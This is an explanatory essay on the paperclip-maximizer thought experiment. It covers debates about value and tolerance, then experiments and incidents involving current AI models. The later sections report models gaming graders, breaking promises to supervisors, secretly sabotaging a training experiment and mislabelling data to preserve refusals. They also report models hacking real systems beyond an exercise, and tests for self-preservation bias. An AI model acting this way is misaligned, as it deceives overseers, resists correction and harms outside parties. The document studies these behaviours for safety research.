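How much calling the outcome bad assumes about value depends on why it is called bad. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates two worries that people often conflate. One is that the AI would kill everyone, steal what they own and overthrow their governments. The other is that its values would steer everything that happened from then on, so that the future would be worth almost nothing.

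### Killing everyone and wasting the future

Anyone who believes it is wrong to kill billions of people who want to live, for the sake of paperclips, has enough reason to call the extinction a catastrophe. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian would all agree that it is wrong, though for different reasons, and none of them needs a view about how distant galaxies should be used.

A few people question whether the outcome would be bad at all. One commenter on Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* said that it could be fine to kill a terrorist to save a million people, so an AI that killed everyone would not necessarily have done something bad. But the deaths in the thought experiment produce only paperclips, so the same reasoning would justify them only if paperclips were worth a great deal.

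The claim that the whole future would be worthless needs a stronger premise. Carlsmith cites an estimate that about twenty billion galaxies are within reach, which would contain 2 × 10^21 stars if each has a hundred billion. Suppose a machine leaves people the Sun and its planets and turns everything else into paperclips. Nobody dies if there are no aliens, and people could live well on Earth for a very long time. Someone who cares mainly about how we treat those who already exist may find little to object to, but someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives make a future twice as good will say that the machine has destroyed nearly all the value the future could have had.

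An outcome can also be good even though the act that produced it was wrong. If an AI painlessly killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with beings kinder and happier than we are, it would have committed mass murder even though the resulting future would be very good.

An edit to LessWrong's entry on the paperclip maximizer reflects the same difference. The entry used to say that any future AI with general intelligence must have something close to human values "if it is not to destroy us". It now says this only of an AI with full power over everything it could reach, and it says such an AI would otherwise destroy "most potential from a human perspective". The machine that leaves us one star would not destroy us, but it would destroy most of that potential.

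### A judge who welcomes strange minds

Someone could object that "worth almost nothing" only means "worth almost nothing to us". A medieval monk might see no point in most of what goes on in a modern city, and people today might be just as narrow about the far future.

Yudkowsky answers by judging the outcome from a broad standpoint. *Cosmopolitan value*, an encyclopedia entry he last edited in 2017, describes this standpoint as tolerant of beings and ways of life that seem strange at first. It covers what people value now and what they would value if they knew more, thought for longer and understood themselves better.

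In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky said that his argument depends on this judge's verdict, not on the size or simplicity of the shapes. In his view, a squiggle of nickel as big as a solar system would be worth no more than a tiny one. He guessed that the shapes would be small, because an AI that gets one point per object can score more by using less material for each. But he put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at only about one in four, and thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more. He also said it wouldn't shock him if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than ours.

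Suppose the judge visits a planet of squid-like creatures that talk by changing colour, have no families and spend their lives competing to grow coral. None of it makes sense at first, but after a year the judge has begun to understand their jokes and has a favourite reef. The judge could travel through a galaxy of paperclips for a thousand years without finding anyone to learn from.

A judge who values discovery for its own sake might give the machine some credit for the great deal of mathematics and engineering needed to turn a galaxy into paperclips. How much credit it deserves depends on whether anyone is there to appreciate the discoveries, and whether the machine keeps making them once it has found the best way to make paperclips.

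The machine's own satisfaction is harder to assess. Suppose that a future is good to the extent that its inhabitants get what they want. If the machine kills eight billion people and then makes a trillion conscious copies of itself, all of which want paperclips and get them, that future counts as very good. Carlsmith thinks that pure preference utilitarianism, the view that only satisfying preferences matters, fails partly because of paperclip maximizers and sadists. Most people would probably agree, but they would then be judging which satisfied preferences make the world better, as even someone with a generous view of what is valuable must do.

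The LessWrong post *your terminal values are complex and not objective* argues that anyone's idea of cosmopolitanism is very complicated, and full of human and cultural concepts that many people in other times and places don't share. That seems right. Cosmopolitanism is a human ideal of open-mindedness, and a paperclip maximizer wouldn't share it. But a human ideal can still protect other beings, as the belief that it is wrong to torture animals does.

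The objection does mean that we can't claim to be neutral when we call the outcome bad. If there are no moral facts and someone were delighted by a universe of paperclips, we could only tell them that we cared about other things, and try to stop them.

### Paperclips as a loaded example

The LessWrong user Slimepriestess, commenting on *Being nicer than Clippy*, complained that paperclips are a misleading stand-in for alien values. Mozart might have found today's electronic music an incomprehensible noise, but he might also have loved it, or disliked it and still recognized its maker as a fellow musician. Someone who would never collect stamps can still find a collection beautiful, but paperclips are "a sort of anti-art item", like tyres or bank statements.

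Slimepriestess thinks a machine that maximized music would be easier to live with than one that maximized paperwork, and more likely to exist, because agents seem naturally drawn to novelty. Even paperclips would seem different if each one were unique and represented a moment in its owner's life.

Defenders can reply that the example is dull on purpose, so that nobody will side with the machine. If the machine made music, a discussion of whether a clever mind could want something worthless would turn into an argument about whether the music was good.

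The paperclip example can show that a worthless goal is possible, but not how common such goals are. Similarly, a lecturer teaching medical students to recognize a broken bone will pick an X-ray with an obvious fracture, but that X-ray can't be used to estimate how many sore ankles are broken. LessWrong's entry defines a squiggle maximizer as an AI that values "something that humans would consider almost worthless", so the conclusion that its future would be almost worthless follows from the definition.

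The missing claim needs a separate argument. The encyclopedia entry *random utility function* calls this claim "complexity of value". If we picked a utility function at random, the best world it could lead to would very probably have almost no value and be "the moral equivalent of paperclips". The claim depends on what "at random" means, and the entry sets conditions on how to pick. By itself, the claim is also of little use for predicting the goals of an AI trained on human writing, because nobody picks those goals at random.

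Slimepriestess relies on a link between complexity, novelty and value, which is also doubtful. A screen of random static is extremely complicated, and every frame is new, but people don't want to watch it. A complicated alien goal could produce something we could admire only if we, or the generous judge, could learn to follow its complexity.

The complaint also concerns only how good the resulting future would be, not the harm done in bringing it about. A machine that turned people into loudspeakers to play astonishing music would still have killed them.

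### Hanson's charge of prejudice

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who worry about AI are treating AIs as outsiders. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he asks why people are so willing to "other" AIs, and answers that part of the reason is probably prejudice, because "some recoil from the very idea of a metal mind". Elsewhere he says that hearing about capable beings who differ from us triggers a general fear of difference, and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for this reaction.

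In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder and steal, and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson denies both. He expects companies to design AIs to fit into jobs that humans do now, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain us. He also thinks future humans will be stranger than we expect. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, mostly because of competition and economic change, and he expects this to continue. If future humans and future AIs are about equally alien, he argues, it is prejudice to fear only the AIs.

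The charge of prejudice against machines doesn't fit the thought experiment, because the story would end just as badly if a human dictator had the same goal and the same power. Carlsmith recommends imagining conscious humans with very different values in the AIs' place. He also points out that people like Yudkowsky are happy to care about conscious minds made of silicon, and that some differences do justify fear. If your neighbour likes murder and you don't, you have good reason to worry when he gains power.

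Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from "AIs will fit into the economy" to "AIs will have values like ours". He also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the power to enforce them. Commenters on *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* disagreed about whether developers can choose even roughly what an AI will value.

Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about future humans more seriously. One could argue that because we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs, we shouldn't try to fix our descendants'. But almost anyone is glad to have the values they were created with. Beings who loved suffering would also be grateful that nobody had prevented them.

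A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve after thinking it through. Perhaps Aristotle, given good arguments, would come to agree that slavery is wrong. If so, stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. If he is right, the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our descendants. That sounds more like a reason to steer the future than to leave it alone, though Carlsmith admits he is still uncomfortable with the idea of controlling later people's values.

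One commenter thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's case. Clever people could in principle band together and overpower everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. The commenter argued that AIs might not form a side either.

### Humans as paperclip maximizers to each other

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies Hanson's worry to Yudkowsky's own theory. The "atheism" in the title means distrust. Yudkowsky doesn't trust nature, or intelligence by itself, to produce anything good, but he has some trust in human hearts, and Carlsmith asks whether that trust is justified.

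Yudkowsky describes a world in which people live happily inside simulations and have no contact with reality, as one example of how slightly wrong values could ruin the future. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with that world. If they kept this view on reflection, and Yudkowsky is right about what it leads to, they are paperclip maximizers from his point of view. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might, on reflection, settle on slightly different definitions of the best pleasure. Each would then regard a universe built around another's definition as a waste.

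Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But when the theories are taken to extremes, Alexander jokes, utilitarianism fills the universe with rats on heroin, while religion has everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

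If small differences in values are disastrous, then we can't trust our neighbours with the future, or even ourselves next year, since we might read a book or fall in love and want something slightly different. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. But if a human future can be good despite some differences in values, perhaps an AI's values needn't be exactly right either, though a literal paperclip maximizer's would still be far too different. Yudkowsky could answer that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough and AIs would not, but Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended this.

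Carlsmith concludes that much of the danger comes from assuming that someone has total power. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together partly by making sure no one gets that much power, so they never find out what their neighbours would do with it. But he doesn't think a balance of power is enough, because a balance between staple and thumbtack maximizers might leave no people alive. He thinks those who care about good things also need enough power to protect them.

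One commenter thought even this was too pessimistic. If we are worse off whenever powerful agents with other values join the world, then population growth should also be bad for us, since every newborn reduces our share of power. But the commenter doubted that life would be better with 800 million people than with 8 billion. The comparison works for newcomers who trade, obey the law and have no shared reason to oppose us. The commenter accepted that things could go very badly with AIs that were warlike or formed a natural alliance.

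### The neighbours who love paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that the paperclip maximizer looks a lot like a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the total happiness in the universe. A strict utilitarian with enough power would also take our atoms to make something that produces more happiness, as in the case Häggström borrowed from Bostrom.

Replacing paperclips with a more attractive product doesn't make the machine safe to live with. A different part of ethics, which Carlsmith calls niceness, protects people. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want, just because they want it. Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who practise something like factory farming. He assumed that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens to escape.

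Carlsmith then imagines a group of humans whose main wish is to make paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they stack their boxes of paperclips in their own gardens. A strict utilitarian might object to using so much wire this way, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and fans of noise music.

The group works hard and cooperates well, and everyone else gets richer too. Over several decades it honestly earns more wealth and influence than all other groups combined. We somehow know that it will never break the law or harm anyone. Other people will have homes and land that are vast by today's standards, but most of the resources in reachable space will become paperclips.

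Carlsmith thinks this would still be "a catastrophic waste of potential", but a different kind of wrong from murder, if it would be wrong at all. He compares it to losing a race with another country to settle empty land, rather than to being invaded, because the distant galaxies never belonged to us.

The difference affects what people may do in response. If five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if there is no other way to survive. If you are dying and five pedestrians block the only road to the hospital, you may not run them over. A machine that tries to take people's atoms is like the intruders, so people may use force against it. People may compete and campaign against neighbours who merely outbid them for galaxies, but they may not kill them.

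Tolerance also limits what people who dislike paperclips may do. Suppose Fridman wakes up among peaceful aliens who use all their resources to make paperclips and cause no suffering. Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave them alone, even if he could take over and convert their factories to something more fun. Someone who conquers others to spread better values treats them as the paperclip maximizer would.

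Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, replied that utilitarians can accept all this. If happiness means getting to live as you like, a utilitarian will let the group have its paperclips, provided this doesn't greatly harm anyone else. That is true in ordinary cases, but it protects the group only while leaving it alone produces the most happiness overall. Carlsmith wants to protect its members even when somebody else could make better use of their wire.

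A commenter called tailcalled objected to his own view that a rule about respecting boundaries doesn't explain why parents may send their children to school and have them vaccinated but may not abuse them. AIs would make this problem worse, because someone could produce huge numbers of copies of the simplest mind that counts as having rights. If each copy were entitled to a garden, a trillion copies of a paperclip lover could take everything without breaking a rule.

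Carlsmith admits that the details are hard and that basic liberal rules are not enough. Everyone might obey the law while love, beauty and even consciousness gradually disappeared. To prevent that, people who care about those things need some power, and they need to use it.

### Keeping the options open

Bostrom does not think human values must win everywhere. His later paper *AI creation and the cosmic host* suggests that humanity is probably not alone, and that the preferences and agreements of far more powerful beings may already dominate the cosmos. He writes that insisting on our own norms at all costs "may be objectionable and unwise", and recommends humility.

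Carlsmith asks how far this should go on Earth. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely capable AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, to the extent that they would agree. He included all of humanity, not just the programmers, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks those reasons would also apply to AIs with other values, if by then we shared the world with AIs that could be wronged. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice, and doing so because their values differ from ours would also justify excluding many people.

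The computer scientist Wei Dai gave a practical reason for excluding them, at least at first. Suppose our descendants study ethics for millions of years and learn what is right, but by then control only a small part of the universe because they gave the rest away. If they had kept it, they could still have given it away later. Giving it away too early might be an irreversible moral catastrophe.

Carlsmith answered that the programmers could say the same about the rest of humanity. They could keep all the power for now, work out what is right, and share the power later if sharing it turned out to be right.

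Wei Dai saw two differences. The first is that other people would not trust the programmers to reflect well or to share afterwards, so a plan to keep the power would start a fight. The second is that the programmers should not trust themselves, because small groups that try to solve morality alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck, and only humanity as a whole has a record of steady progress in philosophy. Wei Dai added that including all of humanity is partly a way of not taking power from people who already have it, whereas Carlsmith was talking about giving AIs power they lack.

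This last difference might disappear once AIs owned property, ran companies or had allies. Excluding them would then also mean taking something from them, and they too might fight. In the same discussion, Tamsin Leake suggested giving every being whose interests matter a fair share of the future, regardless of how much it could seize. A paperclip maximizer would then get some paperclips, though fewer than it could make by killing everyone.

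## What current AI systems show about coherent and alien goals

Testing today's AI models can change our estimate of how likely people are to build something like a paperclip maximizer with present methods, but it can't show that such a machine is impossible. The orthogonality thesis covers every possible mind, so even if every chatbot tested behaves well, a machine of another design could still behave badly.

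Tests also can't settle what would happen if an AI pursued a goal to the extreme. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued that far, would lead to human extinction. A model that sorts invoices without harming anyone is no evidence against this hypothesis, because it isn't pursuing its goal to the extreme. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that anyone will push a goal that far.

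A paperclip maximizer is coherent because everything it does serves one goal, and that goal is alien because nobody else sees any point in it. Real models might have only one of these features. A model could pursue only the goal of curing disease, or it could have very odd goals but pursue them too erratically to do much damage.

### Whether a model fails the same way twice

When an AI does something its developers didn't want, it may be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be blundering, like a tired person who puts the milk in the oven. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of them models that reason at length before answering. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software,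 and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

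Suppose someone asks a model how many paperclips a box holds, and the right answer is 100. In four attempts, the model answers 104, 116, 104 and 116. Its average is 110, which is 10 too high, so the squared bias is 100. Each answer is 6 away from the average, so the variance is 36. The total error is 136, and the error-incoherence is

36 ÷ 136 ≈ 26%.

A model that answered 110 every time would score 0%, because it always makes the same mistake. A model that answered 94 twice and 106 twice would score 100%, because its average is right and all of its error is scatter.

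The most reliable result from Hägele and colleagues is that, on every task, the models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones, and on easy questions their errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy. In a survey, some people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

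In another experiment, more closely related to the question of goals, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. As they made the models larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to get there reliably. If powerful AIs developed in the same way, they would tend to have the right goal before they were good at pursuing it, the reverse of the order in Yudkowsky's account. But every example in the training data headed for the correct target, so the experiment couldn't produce a goal that nobody had intended.

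People can reduce scatter by averaging. Combining 32 independent attempts at a question cuts the variance to about a thirty-second of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged. This works for an exam question, but an AI that has already deleted a company's records can't average that decision with 31 others.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

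### What error-incoherence leaves out

Critics object that this is a peculiar meaning for "incoherent". In ordinary speech, people are incoherent when they contradict themselves or can't stick to a plan. Error-incoherence measures neither, and it doesn't measure how large the errors are. If the right answer were 100 paperclips, a model that alternated between 99 and 101 would score 100%, the worst possible score, while a model that always answered 5,000 would score 0%. A superintelligence that hardly ever failed at anything could therefore also score 100%.

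The measure can also make deliberate behaviour look accidental. Suppose a model secretly sabotages a task in one of every hundred attempts, always in the same way and for the same reason. If an honest attempt counts as 1 and a sabotaged one as 0, the model averages 0.99 against a target of 1. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the error-incoherence is 99%. Skilled play can look random too, since the safest way to play rock-paper-scissors against a clever opponent is to choose unpredictably.

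Most of the test questions also measure ability. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong probably wasn't trying to, so the pattern of its mistakes reveals little about its goals. If it had a hidden goal and expected to be caught for acting on it, it would answer the chemistry questions as well as it could, and testers would see only mistakes caused by a lack of ability.

Despite these strong objections, the results are weak evidence against the squiggle maximizer as a forecast. If training produced great skill at pursuing goals long before it produced the right goal, capable models should often fail in consistent and purposeful ways, but on long tasks these models mostly didn't. The evidence is weak partly because developers are working hard to make models finish long projects reliably, and a model that can do so might pursue a wrong goal just as reliably.

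The results weaken the factory story even less. Hägele and colleagues point out that bias can come from the training objective when it differs from what the developers intended. They think this hardly happened in their tests, where the targets were goals such as correct answers and working software. They worry that this kind of bias would dominate if developers trained very capable models on a badly chosen objective, since more capable models would pursue that objective more accurately.

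### Whether a model's preferences fit together

A model can make inconsistent errors and still have stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then made each model choose between two outcomes at a time, and repeated each question with the order reversed.

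From these choices they tried to work out a utility function for each model. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve instead of a single number. If two outcomes have average utilities μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the chance that the model picks the first is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of one half each, this is Φ(1), or about 84%.

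Utility functions of this kind described larger models better than smaller ones. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models had them in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

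This supports the idea that models become more coherent as they improve, but a model can rank outcomes consistently without planning to bring about the one it ranks highest. Similarly, a person can have consistent preferences about parrots and never buy one. Forced choices between two sentences also have no consequences for the model.

As models improved, their utility functions became more alike, even when different companies had built them. If training produced goals at random, the models should have drifted apart, so their preferences did not look arbitrary. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the models converged because the companies train on much the same human writing. Stronger models also tended to give especially low ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though there were exceptions.

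Some of the shared preferences were still disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed. This resembles goal preservation, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist being changed.

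When researchers estimated how a model trades one good against another, the results usually fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity. A powerful AI with such preferences would have a reason to divide its resources among the things it valued, because each additional unit of a good would add less utility than the last.

Later work casts doubt on whether a model has a single set of preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' choices across deployment contexts, the settings in which people use them. In 37% of context pairs, a model's preferences among countries differed significantly. About 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of contexts, and the rate at which models traded one good for another typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. A shift of that size could change a rate of ten lives for one to 25 for one, or to four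 for one.

These changes followed a pattern. A model may have fairly consistent preferences as a medical adviser and different but equally consistent ones as a shopping assistant. That fits Amodei's picture of models with many motives and personas much better than the picture of a machine with one fixed goal. It is only partly reassuring, because *LLMs Contain Multitudes* warns that a model that seems safe in one context may not be safe in another.

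### Learning to please the grader

Trainers rewarded a small program for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. The coin was on the right during training, so the two goals led to the same behaviour. Similarly, much of a language model's training relies on an automated grader that scores its work, and the model might learn to aim for a high score instead of doing the work well.

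It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards helping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these goals by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of model behavior to imitate. If both copies wrote code in the way they believed the grader preferred, they were following the grader over the users.

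To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained some models to please a particular party, such as users or the company's leaders, and confirmed that the test could identify that party. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their responses to conflicts between other parties changed much less.

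The researchers also gave the models a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 points to 86.

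This is the best evidence here of inner misalignment. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour sharply and predictably with what it believed about the grader, so it wasn't blundering, and nobody had told it to break promises. But unlike models that companies release, it had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Some models also recognized that they were in a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

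The experiment can't show whether a model seeks its grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A paperclip maximizer in training would seek approval for the second reason.

Wanting high scores is a less alien goal than wanting paperclips. We can understand why training would produce it, and developers can look for it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against looking only for this goal, because an AI might instead want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want developers to deploy it whether or not it scores well. These goals could arise for similar reasons but carry different risks.

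*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one with a flawed measure of success and one that involved tampering with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This supports reading the paperclip maximizer as a case of over-optimization.

### An assigned task pursued recklessly

Researchers also look for instrumental convergence by describing a situation to a model and reading its reply. In one scenario from *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), the model is organizing a climate conference with the goal of having the greatest positive impact. It has access to the attendee list and learns that influential sceptics plan to come. A second model scores the reply from 0 to 1 by how clearly it shows an aim nobody asked for, such as deceiving people or gaining resources.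 *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks instead for inconsistent decisions. A model might recommend replacing an outdated system but find reasons to keep it when that system is the model itself.

These tests are easy to repeat, but a model that writes about removing sceptics from a guest list may not remove them when it has the chance. Real incidents show what models do in practice, though they are rarer and harder to study.

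In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. In each case, a model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model online. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

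Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that the internet they could reach was simulated. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. When Anthropic reran part of the most serious incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

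One detail closely matches the theory of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for money to buy a number. Its only reason to seek money was to finish the exercise. In this respect it behaved like the paperclip maximizer, though its goal was much smaller.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, or that they tried to hide what they had done or work with other AIs. The simplest explanation is that the models pursued their instructions recklessly. That explanation supports the factory story but not the squiggle version. However, Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents as well.

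The models' behavior was also somewhat inconsistent. Another model realized that it was attacking real systems and stopped at once, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

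Salespeople who mislead customers to meet a monthly target behave in much the same way. They may not want to hurt anyone, but they find a reason to ignore each doubt that comes up. Even if their manager established that they had no secret ambitions, they could still mislead customers.

### Acting on a moral objection

Models have also worked against their instructions when they had a goal of their own. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 14 models from six companies in simulated workplaces and searched for serious misbehaviour.

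In one simulation, an AI agent ran an experiment for a research team that planned to train a model. The agent objected that the training was wrong because it might remove the model's ability to withdraw its consent, but the team decided to go ahead. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly changed the experiment and presented the changed version as legitimate. In one of those runs, the change kept the training from having any effect. Gemini intervened openly in eight other runs. Most of the other models also intervened in some runs, but only one did so secretly, and only once.

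In another experiment, models labelled whether a second model had followed its instructions. The second model had refused, for instance because it objected to helping with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the incorrect label about 86% of the time. The rate was only about 17% when they told it that the incorrect label would be used this way instead.

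Like the promise-breaking test, this experiment changes only what a model believes and then tests whether its behaviour changes. The large difference shows that Mythos Preview was acting on a preference about future models. When Lynch and colleagues allowed it to decline to give a label, it usually declined, but it still gave the wrong label about 4% of the time.

These models deliberately pursued goals that conflicted with their instructions, but the goals were recognizably human. A civil servant might also be tempted to deliberately misplace the paperwork for a surveillance programme. The results weaken both the idea that an AI's unintended goals must be alien and the idea that humanlike goals make an AI easy to control. They fit Carlsmith's suggestion that we picture an AI whose idea of honesty or helpfulness is slightly off. Developers wanted their models to object to mass surveillance,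 but not to falsify records to prevent it.

In a simulated company, a founder who had paid himself with company money asked GPT-5.5 to help mislead the investors. In some runs it helped him, in another it refused, and in others it secretly warned the investors. Inconsistency explains this behavior better than one stable goal, which is unlikely to produce all three responses. Small differences in what the model noticed might still explain some of them.

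The percentages are poor estimates of what models do in ordinary use because Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour, and often adjusted them to particular models. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs, the output also mentioned that the situation might be a test. The experiments do show that such behaviour can occur, and they give some idea of why.

### Humanlike models that are still dangerous

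*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) argues that the classic case for AI danger fits language models badly. That case predates such models and comes from a time when many people expected an advanced AI to resemble a chess program. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and their goals in conversation seem vaguely human. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine one using up the world to recount a pile of paperclips for its user. To them, this seems to refute the worry about instrumental convergence.

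That conclusion goes too far. An AI doesn't have to be a maximizer to find money or access useful, and Mythos 5 looked for money during an ordinary test. Salib and Goldstein's doubt that such models have random goals is better supported, because models' preferences are growing more similar.

Salib and Goldstein also warned that a newer kind of training might pull models away from humanlike goals. Developers had begun to train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, which is closer to how a program learns chess than to imitation. A year later, Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 sided more with the grader as this kind of training went on. That is a step in the direction they feared, though a wish to please a grader is still a fairly human motive.

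Salib and Goldstein's main argument would apply even if AIs remained humanlike. Humans have fought one another over land, water and trade routes. Two countries may both prefer peace but still go to war because each expects the other to attack first. Powerful AIs and people could be in the same position if they needed the same resources and neither could trust the other's promises. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving sufficiently capable AIs legal rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits.

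None of the experiments on current models tests this argument, which is about how two sides with comparable power would treat each other. Today a company can switch off a model that misbehaves, and the model has nothing to bargain with. The argument also depends on AIs having lasting goals of their own, as countries do. A model whose preferences change with each new job might not keep any goal long enough to fight over it.
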